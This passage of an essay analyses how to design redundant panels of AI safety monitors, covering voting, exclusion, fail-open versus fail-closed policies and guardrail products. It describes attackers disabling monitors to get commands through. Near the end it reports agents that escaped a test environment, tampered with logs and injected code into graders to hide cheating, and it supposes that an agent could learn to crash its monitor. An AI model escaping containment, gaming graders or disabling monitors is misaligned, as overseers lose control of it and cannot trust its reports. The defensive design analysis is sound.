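| 693 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 30.6% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 5.0% |

With three components running, the first failure comes after 333 hours on average, and the second comes 500 hours after that. The majority therefore lasts 833 hours on average, which is less than a single component lasts. Without repair, a 2-of-3 vote is a good choice for a day or a week but not for several months.

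Designers can slow the accumulation by voting at more points. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that must run for its average lifetime, which it does with probability 0.37. Tripling the whole computer lowers this probability to 0.31. Dividing it into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting after each raises it to 0.95, because two failures now stop the computer only if they hit copies of the same module. That figure assumes perfect voting circuits. With 99.9% reliable circuits, reaching 0.95 takes 67 modules and 3.2 times the original computer's equipment. A monitoring system could similarly compare the three monitors' copies of each command before the models read them, so that a damaged copy at one monitor and a crashed model at another don't together leave the panel without a majority.

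More generally, engineers can repair components while the vote continues. The voting software can report which component disagreed without changing how it counts. A mistaken report then leads to an unnecessary inspection, but no healthy component loses its vote. Lyons and Vanderkulk say that modified voting circuits can indicate where a failure occurred, and that engineers can replace the faulty unit while the computer keeps running without error. In the 1,000-hour example, if repairs take ten hours on average, there is only about a 2% chance that a second component fails before the first is back. A working majority then lasts 17,500 hours on average, or about two years, instead of 833 hours.

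This depends on somebody noticing the failure, and disagreement reports may not reveal a monitor that is stuck on "clear". Operators can avoid having to diagnose failures by restarting every component on a schedule. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, by Castro and Liskov, describes a system of replicated computers that does this. The system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the computers become faulty within one short period. A related patent, *Byzantine fault tolerance*, states that the method can restore computers "without necessarily identifying that they have failed or been attacked".

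For a language-model monitor, such a restart would reload the weights, prompt and threshold from a copy that matches the signed manifest. It would clear a hang, corrupted memory or an unauthorised change to the running settings. It wouldn't fix a badly written prompt that the operators had approved, or a defective processor if the monitor restarts on the same one. The monitor returns no verdicts while it restarts, so if three monitors each take five minutes a day, the panel is one short for 15 minutes a day. A fourth monitor would fill the gap, but the voting software would have to track which one is restarting, so the design would include a simple, scheduled form of exclusion.

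The interval between restarts also matters, because masking gives only partial protection until the failed monitor is restarted. If the operators restart each monitor once a day, a monitor that fails at a random time stays on the panel for an average of 12 hours after failing. At 1,000 commands a minute, the panel checks 720,000 commands in that time, 7,200 of them dangerous. With C stuck on "clear", a panel of three would let through about 1,170 more dangerous commands than if all three monitors were working. A panel of five with one monitor stuck on "clear" would let through about 315 more than if all five were working.

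## Exclude the failed component and decide with the rest

Once the system detects that a component has failed, counting that component's output has no benefit, and in a 2-of-3 vote a failed monitor's "clear" can still help outvote a working monitor's alarm. Excluding the failed monitor prevents this soon after the failure is detected, whereas a panel that relies on daily restarts keeps a failed monitor for 12 hours on average.

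In those 12 hours, the panel in the running example misses 1,368 of 7,200 dangerous commands if C is stuck on "clear" and still counted. If the system excludes C at once and lets one alarm from A or B block a command, it misses only 72, fewer than the 202 that three working monitors would miss. But it also blocks about 28,000 harmless commands, compared with 285 when C is stuck and still counted. Few users would tolerate that for long, but the exclusion also alerts the operators that C needs repair. If they bring C back within an hour, the panel misses about six dangerous commands in that time and blocks about 2,350 harmless ones.

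### The exclusion cycle

A complete exclusion has seven steps, shown here for monitor C:

1. Detect the failure. C misses its deadline on ten commands in a row.
2. Identify the failed component. Missing replies point directly to C. If the monitors only disagree, the system has to send all three some test commands with known answers.
3. Exclude it. The collecting software stops counting C and discards any late replies.
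4. Reset the threshold. The software switches from 2-of-3 to a rule that the operators chose in advance for A and B.
5. Announce the degraded state. The software alerts the operators and writes "C excluded" in the log beside every verdict, so nobody later mistakes the gap for a "clear".
6. Start a repair deadline. If C isn't back within, say, four hours, the system moves to a stricter setting or stops the agent.
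7. Re-admit the component after tests. C counts again only when its files match the signed manifest and it has passed a round of test commands.

The software should exclude C and reset the threshold in a single operation. If it drops C and changes the threshold a minute later, the panel requires alarms from both A and B during that minute, a setting that misses 19% of dangerous commands. The log should also record which rule applied to each command, because one alarm and one clear block a command under one rule and allow it under the other.

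The deadline matters because a reduced panel has less protection against the next failure. Without a deadline, operators may get used to the warning and leave C out for months.

### How long five monitors last

The advantage over a fixed panel grows as failures accumulate. Suppose five monitors decide by majority. Each working monitor misses 10% of dangerous commands and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones, and the monitors fail one after another by sticking on "clear". The table compares a fixed 3-of-5 vote with a panel that excludes each failed monitor before the next one fails.

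| Failed monitors | Missed by the fixed panel | Rule after exclusion | Missed after exclusion | Harmless commands blocked after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 2-of-4 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 1-of-2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 100% | 1-of-1 | 10% | 2% |

After the third failure, the fixed panel can no longer block any command, because the two working monitors cannot raise three alarms. If the failed monitors were stuck on "alarm" instead, the third failure would make the panel block every command. The panel that excludes failed monitors can still distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones with one working monitor, although operators may prefer to stop before then.

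If the monitors last 1,000 hours on average and nobody repairs them, the third failure comes after 783 hours on average, the fourth after 1,283 and the fifth after 2,283. Exclusion could therefore nearly triple the panel's life if the health checks caught every failure, but real checks miss some.

The system also has to exclude one failed monitor before the next one fails. When three monitors remain under a 2-of-3 rule and two of them stick on "clear" together, the panel can't block anything until the system has excluded one of the stuck monitors and lowered the threshold. If failures are independent and detection takes 12.5 seconds, the chance that one of four remaining monitors fails before the system has excluded the fifth is about 1 in 72,000. Failures with a shared cause can happen at the same moment, and then exclusion may come too late.

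Designers can also keep some components in reserve, an arrangement called hybrid redundancy. Three components vote, and when one disagrees persistently or fails a health check, a switch replaces it with a spare. The threshold stays at 2-of-3 until the spares run out. With three active monitors and two spares that don't wear out while switched off, the system keeps at least two working monitors for 1,500 hours on average, compared with 783 hours for a fixed vote of five. However, a spare language-model monitor may take minutes to load its weights, and it can have the wrong prompt or an outdated model. Operators therefore have to test both the spares and the switch regularly.

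### Why an evident failure costs less than a hidden one

Schneider's comparison of component counts has already shown the value of detection: surviving f failures takes f + 1 components if they halt detectably and 2f + 1 if they may return anything. Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive Consistency with Multiple Failure Modes*, extended this to systems in which several kinds of failure occur together. They studied computers that exchange messages to agree on a value, and sorted the faulty ones into three classes:

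- A benign fault is evident to every working computer, such as silence or a message that fails its checksum.
- A symmetric fault sends the same wrong value to every recipient.
- An asymmetric fault sends different values to different recipients, like the monitor that sent "alarm" to one counting program and "clear" to another.

For b benign, s symmetric and a asymmetric faults, the number of computers N has to satisfy

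N > 2a + 2s + b + r

where r is the number of rounds in which the computers relay what they have received, and must be at least a. A benign fault uses up one computer, because the others simply ignore it. A symmetric fault uses up two, the faulty computer and a working one to cancel its vote. Each asymmetric fault also needs another round of relaying, which brings its cost to three.

| Failures to survive | All benign | All symmetric | All asymmetric |
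|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 computers | 3 computers | 4 computers |
| 2 | 3 computers | 5 computers | 7 computers |
| 3 | 4 computers | 7 computers | 10 computers |

The saving is largest when the worst kind of failure is rare. To survive one asymmetric fault and two crashes at once, a system needs more than 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 computers, so at least six. A designer who treated all three failures as asymmetric would need ten.

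A health check can therefore reduce the number of components needed by turning hidden failures into evident ones. In a panel of five monitors with one trusted program counting their verdicts, the working monitors still have a majority after two hidden failures, or after one hidden failure and two that the program has already excluded.

The saving depends on every recipient detecting the failure. Suppose two programs count the votes and each waits two seconds for C's. C's "alarm" reaches one program after 1.9 seconds and the other after 2.1, so one counts it and the other excludes C. A slow reply, seemingly the mildest kind of failure, has become asymmetric. The programs can prevent this by agreeing on which verdicts are valid before they count them, or the designer can give that decision to one program.

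Lincoln and Rushby (1993) found a flaw in Thambidurai and Park's algorithm and published a corrected one that works within the same bound. In their version, a working computer that relays an error marks it as a report, so that the others don't mistake it for the sender's own error. Monitoring software likewise needs to distinguish "C returned an error" from "the program that reports on C returned an error".

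### Bypass and trip in nuclear reactors

Reactor operators follow written rules for most of the exclusion cycle. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model rules that individual plants adapt. The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* explains the reasons for these rules at plants designed by Combustion Engineering. Four channels, A to D, measure each quantity, such as pressure. If two channels measure the same quantity beyond its limit, the system cuts the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core.

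Six circuits do the voting, one for each pair of channels (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). Each circuit can shut down the reactor if both of its channels indicate danger. To bypass channel A, operators disable its contacts in the three circuits that include it. The other three circuits then form a 2-of-3 vote among B, C and D. Channel A's display keeps working, so technicians can watch the channel while they repair it. Operators can instead put channel A in trip, which makes it count as a permanent alarm, so any one of the other three channels can shut down the reactor.

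| Failed channels | How operators set them | Rule for the working channels |
|---|---|---|
| One | Bypassed | 2-of-3 |
| One | Tripped | 1-of-3 |
| Two | One bypassed, one tripped | 1-of-2 |

The NRC prefers bypass when a single channel has failed, because the remaining 2-of-3 vote can tolerate one more failed channel in either direction. Putting the failed channel in trip would leave a 1-of-3 rule, under which another channel that fails towards "alarm" would shut the reactor down unnecessarily. If two channels have failed, bypassing both would leave a 2-of-2 rule, under which one further failure could prevent a necessary shutdown. The safety analysis doesn't allow for that, so operators have to put one of the two in trip, and an interlock stops them from bypassing the same measurement in two channels.

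Three channels would meet the basic requirements, but the fourth lets operators take one out for maintenance and still have a 2-of-3 vote. If a panel has only three monitors, excluding one leaves two, and the designer has to choose between a rule that one monitor stuck on "clear" can defeat and a rule that one monitor stuck on "alarm" can defeat. A designer who expects to exclude monitors regularly should therefore start with at least four.

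The fifth revision of the NRC's model rules, *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), gives operators one hour to put a failed channel in bypass, which avoids needless shutdowns, or in trip, which is more cautious. They then typically have 48 hours to repair the channel or put it in trip, although a plant with an approved method can calculate its own time limit from the risk. If they miss a deadline, they have six hours to shut down the reactor or, for two of the protective functions, to reduce its power below 15%.

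The NRC justifies the 48 hours with operating experience showing that a second channel rarely fails at random within that time. If each channel failed once in ten years on average, the chance that one of the other three would fail within 48 hours would be about 1 in 600. That reasoning covers only independent failures. If the same fault affects several channels, the others may already have failed when operators bypass the first one. A 1-of-3 rule gives more protection in that case because one working channel can shut down the reactor.

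The rules also apply to channels that still partly work. A channel's alarm limit often drifts slightly, so the channel would still act, but late. If the limit has drifted beyond the allowed value, operators must declare the channel inoperable immediately. They don't have to judge, while the reactor is running, whether a somewhat late channel is good enough. Operators of AI monitors could similarly decide in advance how low a monitor's catch rate may fall before the system excludes it.

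To find failures, operators compare the channels about every 12 hours and test most of them about every 92 days. If they find a channel's limit outside its expected range during a test, the drift may be a symptom of another fault, so the NRC requires an evaluation to confirm that the channel works properly before it returns to service. Technicians must also reset the limit to within a set tolerance or declare the channel inoperable.

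### Who chooses the setting

A failed sensor can change the voting rule before anyone decides how to treat it. *RPS PZR Pressure Channel Failure*, a question from a 2018 exam for reactor operators, describes four pressure channels that shut down the reactor if two read too low. Three read 2,235 pounds per square inch, and the fourth has failed and reads 0. The failed channel counts as an alarm, so any one of the other three can now cause a shutdown. In a vote on high pressure, the same reading would count as "clear". One broken sensor can therefore make one protective function more sensitive and another less sensitive until the operators deliberately set each function.

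Digital systems can change the voting rule automatically when a component fails. *Protection System (PS)* describes a design for a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, in which every signal has both a value and a status. If a calculation receives an input with a faulty status, it marks its result as faulty too. The voting software disregards any faulty signal it receives and changes the voting rule. A computer under test marks its outputs "TEST" or "ERROR", and the receiving computers treat that computer as failed. Monitoring software could use the same method so that a program several steps later doesn't treat a missing verdict as "clear".

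The designers decided separately for each safety function whether the rule should move towards acting or away from it. For a reactor shutdown it always moves towards acting, as it does for most other functions. But for a relief valve that protects the cold reactor against excess pressure, it moves towards keeping the valve closed, presumably because opening it needlessly would release coolant. An AI agent's commands may need similar exceptions. Blocking a file deletion is usually safe, but blocking a command that stops a runaway program could cause the damage the monitors are meant to prevent.

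The same design has pairs of voting computers. Normally both must signal a shutdown before their division acts, which prevents one faulty computer from stopping the reactor needlessly. If only one of them is working, its signal is enough. This is the same change from a 2-of-2 to a 1-of-1 rule as in the monitoring example, built into the system before any failure occurs.

Other plants leave the decision to people. In the reactors that *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes, operators bypass a division's voting logic with a key switch. Interlocks then prevent them from bypassing any other division, and certain bypasses appear on the control room's alarm panel. Hunton, England and colleagues (2020), in *Vendor-Independent Design Requirements for a Boiling Water Reactor Safety System Upgrade*, likewise want a control room alarm when an output switch fails, even though the system can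 tolerate that failure.

### Diagnostics in industrial controllers

Factories and chemical plants use safety controllers that shut down equipment when a measurement becomes dangerous. Many follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. When a redundant controller detects a dangerous fault in one of its channels, the standard allows it either to bring the equipment to a safe state or to isolate the faulty channel and keep operating during the repair. If the repair takes longer than the designers assumed in their reliability calculation, the controller has to bring the equipment to a safe state.

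The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to reliability calculations, shows how much immediate detection reduces the time a channel is out of action. Suppose a channel suffers dangerous failures at a rate λ, repairs take an average time M, and technicians test the channel fully at intervals of T. If built-in diagnostics reveal each failure immediately, the channel is out of action for a fraction λM of the time. If only the full test can reveal the failures, each stays hidden for T/2 on average, and the fraction rises to λ(M + T/2).

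With one failure per 100,000 hours, eight-hour repairs and a yearly test, the channel is not working 0.008% of the time if diagnostics find every failure and 4.4% if they find none. Finding 90% of failures reduces the 4.4% to about 0.45%, and finding 99% reduces it to about 0.05%. Nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the few failures that diagnostics miss, so better detection helps far more than faster repairs.

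Some failures escape both the diagnostics and the yearly test, and The 61508 Association treats these as lasting until someone replaces the equipment. Suppose diagnostics find 90% of failures, the yearly test finds 9%, and neither finds the remaining 1%. Over a 20-year life, the channel is out of action about 1.3% of the time, and the undetected 1% of failures causes more than two thirds of that downtime. For an AI monitor, the undetected failures could involve a type of attack that is missing from the test commands.

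If technicians test two redundant channels on the same day, both are most likely to have hidden failures just before that day. The chance that both are out of action together is then a third higher than if their periods of hidden failure were unrelated. Operators of AI monitors can reduce this overlap by spreading full tests over the week instead of testing every monitor on Monday morning.

These formulas assume random hardware failures at a constant rate, and The 61508 Association warns that actual rates can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. A failure caused by a supplier's model update or a badly written prompt is not a random hardware failure, so operators of language-model monitors would have to measure how often their own monitors fail instead of taking λ from an equipment database. Detecting failures sooner helps whatever their cause.

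### Five satellites to detect, six to exclude

Satellite navigation shows how much extra information exclusion needs. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. It has to solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs signals from four satellites. Signals from any four suitably positioned satellites give a position even if one signal is wrong, and the receiver can't detect the mistake.

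With five satellites, the receiver has one more measurement than it needs to calculate a position. If all five measurements are correct, they agree on a position to within normal measurement error, so a large disagreement reveals a fault. The receiver still can't identify the bad signal, because any four signals fit some position exactly. It can only warn the user to stop relying on the position.

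With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and check whether the other five give consistent measurements. If only one satellite's signal is bad and the satellites are well placed, only the group that omits that satellite will pass the check. The receiver then excludes it and continues with five, which is enough to detect another fault but not to exclude it.

Ships' clocks follow the same pattern with one unknown instead of four, so a crew can detect a fault with two clocks and tell which clock is wrong with three. In both cases, working instruments give the same reading apart from small measurement errors. Working language-model monitors often disagree, so a single disagreement in a panel of three is a less reliable sign of which one is faulty.

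### Evidence for removing a component

Haeberlen and colleagues make a broader case for detection, comparing it with masking in networks of computers that may fail in arbitrary ways. Masking f faulty computers takes 3f + 1 computers, while detecting them takes f + 1, because a single correct computer can find the evidence. Detection still works if 90% of the computers are faulty. A smaller group is also easier to diversify by giving each computer different software and a separate power supply.

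Detection also takes less communication than masking. With at most one faulty machine, Castro and Liskov's masking protocol needs 29 messages for each request, while Haeberlen and colleagues' detection system, PeerReview, needs six. With two faulty machines, the numbers are 92 and 12. PeerReview can also combine many of its messages, and because its checks can wait, each machine needs only enough capacity for the average load rather than the peak.

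In a network without a central authority, a computer might falsely accuse a healthy one, so PeerReview requires evidence that others can check. Each computer regularly sends out a signed hash of its whole log. If it later presents a log that conflicts with that hash, the two signed records prove that it cheated. Other computers can verify the proof without trusting the accuser, so even a group of malicious computers can't get a correct one expelled by accusing it. Each working computer then stops communicating with the faulty one.

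An AI monitoring system should also require evidence before it excludes a component. If one monitor could remove another just by reporting it as faulty, an attacker who had altered one monitor could use it to remove all the others. A failed hash check, a series of missed deadlines or wrong verdicts on known test commands would be better grounds for exclusion, because the operators can check each independently.

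Some faults leave no such evidence. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage computer that falsely reports that its disk is full, a report that nobody else can check without access to the disk. Similarly, an altered monitor that clears a borderline command may look like a healthy monitor making an ordinary mistake.

Using fewer machines also weakens the guarantee. With f + 1 machines, the network can eventually find a faulty one, but it may already have acted on that machine's output. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that detection alone doesn't guarantee safety. They suggest combining it with masking, so that the vote overrides wrong outputs while the system removes faulty machines before there are too many to outvote.

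## Stop or carry on when too few verdicts are valid

Exclusion works only while enough monitors remain to reach a decision. In the running example, the software has excluded monitor C after it crashed. Then the company that hosts B has an outage, and only A still responds. If all three monitors run on one service, they can all stop responding at the same time. Commands keep arriving, so the system must either block them until enough monitors are back (fail closed) or let them run without the usual check (fail open).

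### The case for stopping

In the example, 1 in 100 of the agent's commands is dangerous, and the same is true of commands that run without being checked by any monitor. Of the commands that a healthy 2-of-3 vote lets through, only about 1 in 3,500 is dangerous. Each command that runs is therefore about 35 times as likely to be dangerous when the system fails open. At 1,000 commands a minute, 600 dangerous commands would run in an hour, compared with about 17 under a healthy vote.

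Stopping also makes the failure visible. Users complain within minutes when an agent stops working, but they see nothing unusual when it carries on without its monitors.

Engineers in industry often build the policy of stopping into the wiring and call it de-energise-to-trip. For example, a spring pushes a burner's fuel valve shut, and an electromagnet holds it open. The safety system stops the fuel by cutting the current. A broken wire or a failed power supply also cuts the current, so the valve closes even if no software recognises the failure. A monitoring system can work the same way if each command needs a new approval to run, because a crashed monitor issues no approvals.

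A case study, Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, shows how this policy can cause an unnecessary shutdown. The turbine had three safety controllers, R, S and T, and a 2-of-3 vote, so one failure should not have stopped it. Over ten minutes, R began to overrun its allotted calculation time, fell out of step with the other two and lost contact with the modules that connect the controllers to the plant. R then switched off its own outputs, which forced every safety channel to its safe value, and the turbine shut down. The log showed fire, gas and emergency-button signals at the same moment, although there was no emergency.

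Nguyen Khac Sau, the engineer who wrote the case study, considers the shutdown correct. He argues that a 2-of-3 vote tolerates a failure only while the controllers stay synchronized, and that safety comes before availability once the system can't verify this. He doesn't explain why the two healthy controllers couldn't outvote R, although the system had three controllers for that purpose. He notes that the earlier warnings gave operators a chance to intervene, and that responding promptly to such warnings may prevent a shutdown.

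The investigators also had to rule out a real fire or gas leak first, because the log showed an alarm. Recording a missing signal as an alarm hides the failure, just as recording it as "clear" does. A system can respond to a missing signal as it would to an alarm and still write "no valid verdict" in the log.

### The case for carrying on

Stopping also does harm, because a system that fails closed when no monitor returns a verdict blocks 99 harmless commands for every dangerous one. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous command is more than 99 times as bad as needlessly blocking a harmless one. Blocking is clearly justified for a command that deletes a customer database, but not for one that saves a draft.

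Sometimes the service itself matters for safety. If a chatbot's content filter breaks and the chatbot stops responding, a person asking what to do about an overdose gets no answer. Electric locks on emergency exits usually release when the power fails because trapping people in a fire is worse than leaving a door unlocked. Systems that flood a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire normally need power to release the gas, since an accidental release could suffocate anyone inside. In each case, the designer has to work out which state is safe when the check or the power fails.

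A check that fails closed also adds its own outages to those of the service. A single monitor that is down 0.1% of the time would stop the agent for almost nine hours a year.

### What AI guardrail products do

Guardrails are checks on a model's inputs, outputs or actions, and many call a separate model that may be unavailable. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that Azure OpenAI, a service through which companies use OpenAI's models, completes a request without filtering if its filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply still has status code 200, which normally indicates success. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the filter results, with a message that the contents are not filtered.

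Microsoft advises customers to check for that object. An application that does so can discard the unfiltered reply, and so fail closed instead of following the default. An application that checks only the status code will treat the reply as filtered. Microsoft's *Content filtering* already described this policy in October 2024. That version gave the error object's location as "content_filter_result", while the current one gives it as "content_filter_results", and code that looks in the wrong place would never find an error.

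Algolia, a search company, gives its customers less warning. According to its 2026 guide to guardrails for AI agents, content passes if the classifier times out, returns an error or reaches its rate limit, so that a guardrail outage doesn't disrupt the agent. Developers see the error in the test area, but in production the guardrails fail open silently. Common causes include an expired key and a wrong model name, which someone has to fix, so an agent could run without guardrails for months.

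The security company Mend takes an approach closer to Microsoft's. By default, its software doesn't treat a guardrail that fails to run as a violation, and the application has to check for an "execution failed" flag. A strict setting raises an error instead.

Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which checks the actions of coding agents through a separate program called a gateway. By default, DefenseClaw allows the action and prints a warning both when the gateway can't be reached and when it sends an unusable answer, such as malformed data. For an unreachable gateway, Cisco argues that a brief gap in monitoring is better than a developer's tool that stops whenever the gateway restarts. It regards an unusable answer as a likely sign of misconfiguration, and blocking the action would keep operators from ignoring the problem. Cisco recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated services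 that several customers share.

The distinction helps with repairs, but the action goes unchecked either way. DefenseClaw's configuration is easy to misread. An older field, also named "fail_mode", defaults to "closed", but the scripts that check the agent's actions don't use it. An operator who sees "closed" could believe that the system blocks unchecked actions when it actually allows them. Switching off the gateway and sending a harmless test command would show whether the system blocks them.

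Other products block by default. AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between applications and models, rejects a request or reply if a check can't finish. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, part of its documentation, AISIX let unchecked requests through by default until version 0.11.0. Operators can still set a particular guardrail to let unchecked content through, and AISIX then records the reason for each bypass.

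AISIX also distinguishes outages from policy matches. Its statistics count both as "blocked", but a second label shows which occurred, according to *Guardrail Policy Behavior*. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* uses two status codes instead: 403 for a violation and, when fail-open is off, 503 for a failed check. However, AISIX doesn't screen uploaded files, and its usage records don't mark the omission, so a record without a bypass doesn't prove that a check took place.

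A product can also switch policies during an outage. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin for Prisma AIRS, a scanner for AI traffic, that blocks by default when a scan fails. After repeated failures (five in the example in cdot65's *Circuit Breaker*), the plugin can also bypass the scanner and return an artificial "allow" until a later test request succeeds. If this bypass overrides the fail-closed setting, the plugin blocks the first few requests in an outage and lets the rest through. Giving the scanner time to recover is sensible, but the plugin could report that it has no verdict instead of returning "allow".

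### How the wording of a rule decides what silence means

If monitor A returns an alarm, B returns a clear and C returns nothing, the rule "block if two monitors return an alarm" lets the command run because there is only one alarm. The rule "proceed only if two monitors return a clear" blocks it because there is only one clear. With three valid verdicts, the two rules always give the same result, so a test with all the monitors running would not reveal the difference.

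| Valid verdicts | "Block if two return an alarm" | "Proceed only if two return a clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | blocks | blocks |
| Two clears | runs | runs |
| One alarm, one clear | runs | blocks |
| One alarm | runs | blocks |
| One clear | runs | blocks |
| None | runs | blocks |

The fourth row is the most troubling because the only working monitor returns an alarm, yet the command still runs under the first rule. The first rule counts a silent monitor as a "clear" and the second counts it as an alarm, so a silent monitor affects the error rates just as a monitor that always gave that answer would.

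A rule that blocks at k alarms out of n matches a rule that proceeds at n − k + 1 clears, as long as every component answers. A designer who hasn't considered missing verdicts could write either one. It is safer to write out the decision for every possible number of valid verdicts, as in the table.

The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" can also cause mistakes. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, which covers a module that analyses network traffic, uses them the other way round. When no module is working, "fail to closed" forwards the traffic and "fail to open" drops it. This matches an electrical switch, which conducts when closed. A specification should therefore name the policy and state what happens to the command.

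### How many valid verdicts are enough

Requiring a minimum number of valid verdicts prevents the system from relying on a panel that is too small. The right minimum depends on how often the panel would fall below it and how much risk remains when the panel meets it. The table assumes that each monitor is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, and has the usual error rates.

| Minimum number of valid verdicts | Time below the minimum each year | Chance that a command is dangerous after exactly that many clears |
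|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 hours | 1 in 93,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 minutes | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 | less than a second | 1 in 970 |
| 0 | none | 1 in 100 |

The last column also shows when the remaining evidence is enough to run the command. After a single clear, running it is the better choice if a missed hazard is less than about 970 times as bad as a needless block. After two clears, the limit is about 9,500. If losing the customer database is 5,000 times as bad as a needless block, one clear isn't enough to allow the deletion, but two are. A command that does less damage might need only one. These limits are too high if the monitors tend to miss the same commands.

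The agent loses less than two minutes of work a year if the panel requires two valid verdicts instead of one, so availability is a weak argument against requiring two. The argument is stronger when the monitors share a service. If that service is down 0.1% of the time, the panel has no valid verdicts for almost nine hours a year. Moving the monitors to separate services would shorten those outages, but lowering the minimum from two to one wouldn't.

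When the number of valid verdicts falls below the minimum, the system could still let the agent read files and make changes that are easy to undo, but hold deletions and outgoing messages until the monitors are working again.

### Why load balancers ignore failed health checks

Cloud companies face a similar problem with web servers and often solve it the other way. A load balancer distributes incoming requests among servers and uses health checks to avoid broken ones. Cloudflare's *Monitor Groups* describes how to combine several checks on one server. The load balancer treats the server as unhealthy only if more than half of the checks that count fail, so with two such checks, a server that fails only one stays in use. Customers can also mark a check as critical, and if that check fails, the load balancer stops using the server at once.

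Some load balancers go further and ignore the health checks when too many servers fail them. By default, Envoy, a widely used open-source program, distributes requests among all the servers when fewer than half of them look healthy.

Capacity is part of the reason. For example, ten servers might each be able to handle 150 requests a second and together receive 1,000. If seven fail their health checks and the load balancer excludes them, the other three receive about 333 requests each and will probably fail too. If it uses all ten, each receives 100. In the worst case, the seven really are broken and 700 requests fail, but the other 300 succeed. If the health checks were wrong, every request succeeds.

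Neither advantage applies to a panel of monitors. Each monitor already judges every command, so excluding C doesn't add to the load on A and B. A request sent to a dead server produces an error, and the user can try again. But if the system counts a dead monitor as working and records its silence as "clear", a dangerous command may run without anyone noticing. When most of the monitors fail their health checks at once, the checks may well be at fault, but the system can hold commands while someone investigates.

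### What someone gains by disabling a monitor

If the system fails open, an attacker can also get a dangerous command through by crashing the monitors, which may not take much skill. Algolia lets content pass when its classifier hits a rate limit, so an attacker could send enough messages to exhaust the limit and then send a harmful one.

The table shows the chance that a dangerous command runs when an attacker has disabled some of the three monitors. In the last two columns, the system excludes the disabled monitors and blocks the command if any remaining monitor raises an alarm.

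| Monitors disabled | Silence counts as "clear" | Exclusion, minimum of one verdict | Exclusion, minimum of two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If a three-monitor panel requires only one valid verdict, an attacker can improve the chance of getting a command through by disabling two monitors and leaving the weakest. Disabling monitors never helps the attacker when the panel requires two valid verdicts. This is a good reason to require two, even for operators who would accept the risk of relying on a single clear verdict during an accidental outage.

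An attacker can still misuse a system that fails closed, because disabling the monitors stops the agent, which may be what an extortionist or competitor wants. Frequent stops also pressure operators to turn the checks off. If the system fails open, operators have too little pressure to repair broken monitors, because the agent keeps running and nobody complains.

The agent itself might disable a monitor. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes models that tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their message logs and injecting malicious code into the software that graded them. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors received. Earlier,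 the agents had used a shared server for software packages so heavily that it became unavailable, so agents can also bring down a service unintentionally.

OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the models' shortcuts by rewarding them. Training could also reinforce crashing a monitor if the environment fails open, because an agent that happens to crash its monitor may then finish more tasks and earn more reward. In an environment that fails closed, the crash ends the task and the agent earns no reward.

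### OpenAI's rules for its own monitors

After the incident, OpenAI expanded the monitors that read its models' written reasoning and check their actions. The August report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond.

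Both rules fail closed, one when staff are unsure and the other when they don't respond. But the report doesn't say what happens to a running evaluation when the monitor itself is down. A crashed monitor raises no alert, so it triggers neither rule. The report mentions automated tests of whether safety controls are working, which could detect the crash, but it doesn't say whether a failed test would stop the evaluation.

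The July evaluations, for example, went ahead without OpenAI's current monitoring system, which OpenAI says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Other alarms did sound. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

OpenAI has since made some work conditional on safeguards being in place. In a separate August statement, it said that many tasks involving Astra, a model it considered potentially dangerous in cyberattacks, would remain paused until they moved to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which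 a model learns from rewards. Both are forms of failing closed, but they apply before work starts or continues, whereas a monitor can crash during a run.

For that stage, the September guidelines recommend live monitoring and an alert that can call a person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An automatic pause is faster than a 30-minute review, but it too depends on a monitor working well enough to raise the alert.

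A later design partly protects against a failed first stage. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers of monitoring that OpenAI presented in October 2026. Simple classifiers screen activity first, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they pass to a second model for review. If the classifiers failed and passed everything, the second model would still review about one in 20 harmful episodes. After 14 such episodes, there is a slightly better than even chance that it has reviewed at least one. Advanced training runs and the company's internal coding agents go straight to the second layer, so the sample doesn't protect them if that layer fails.

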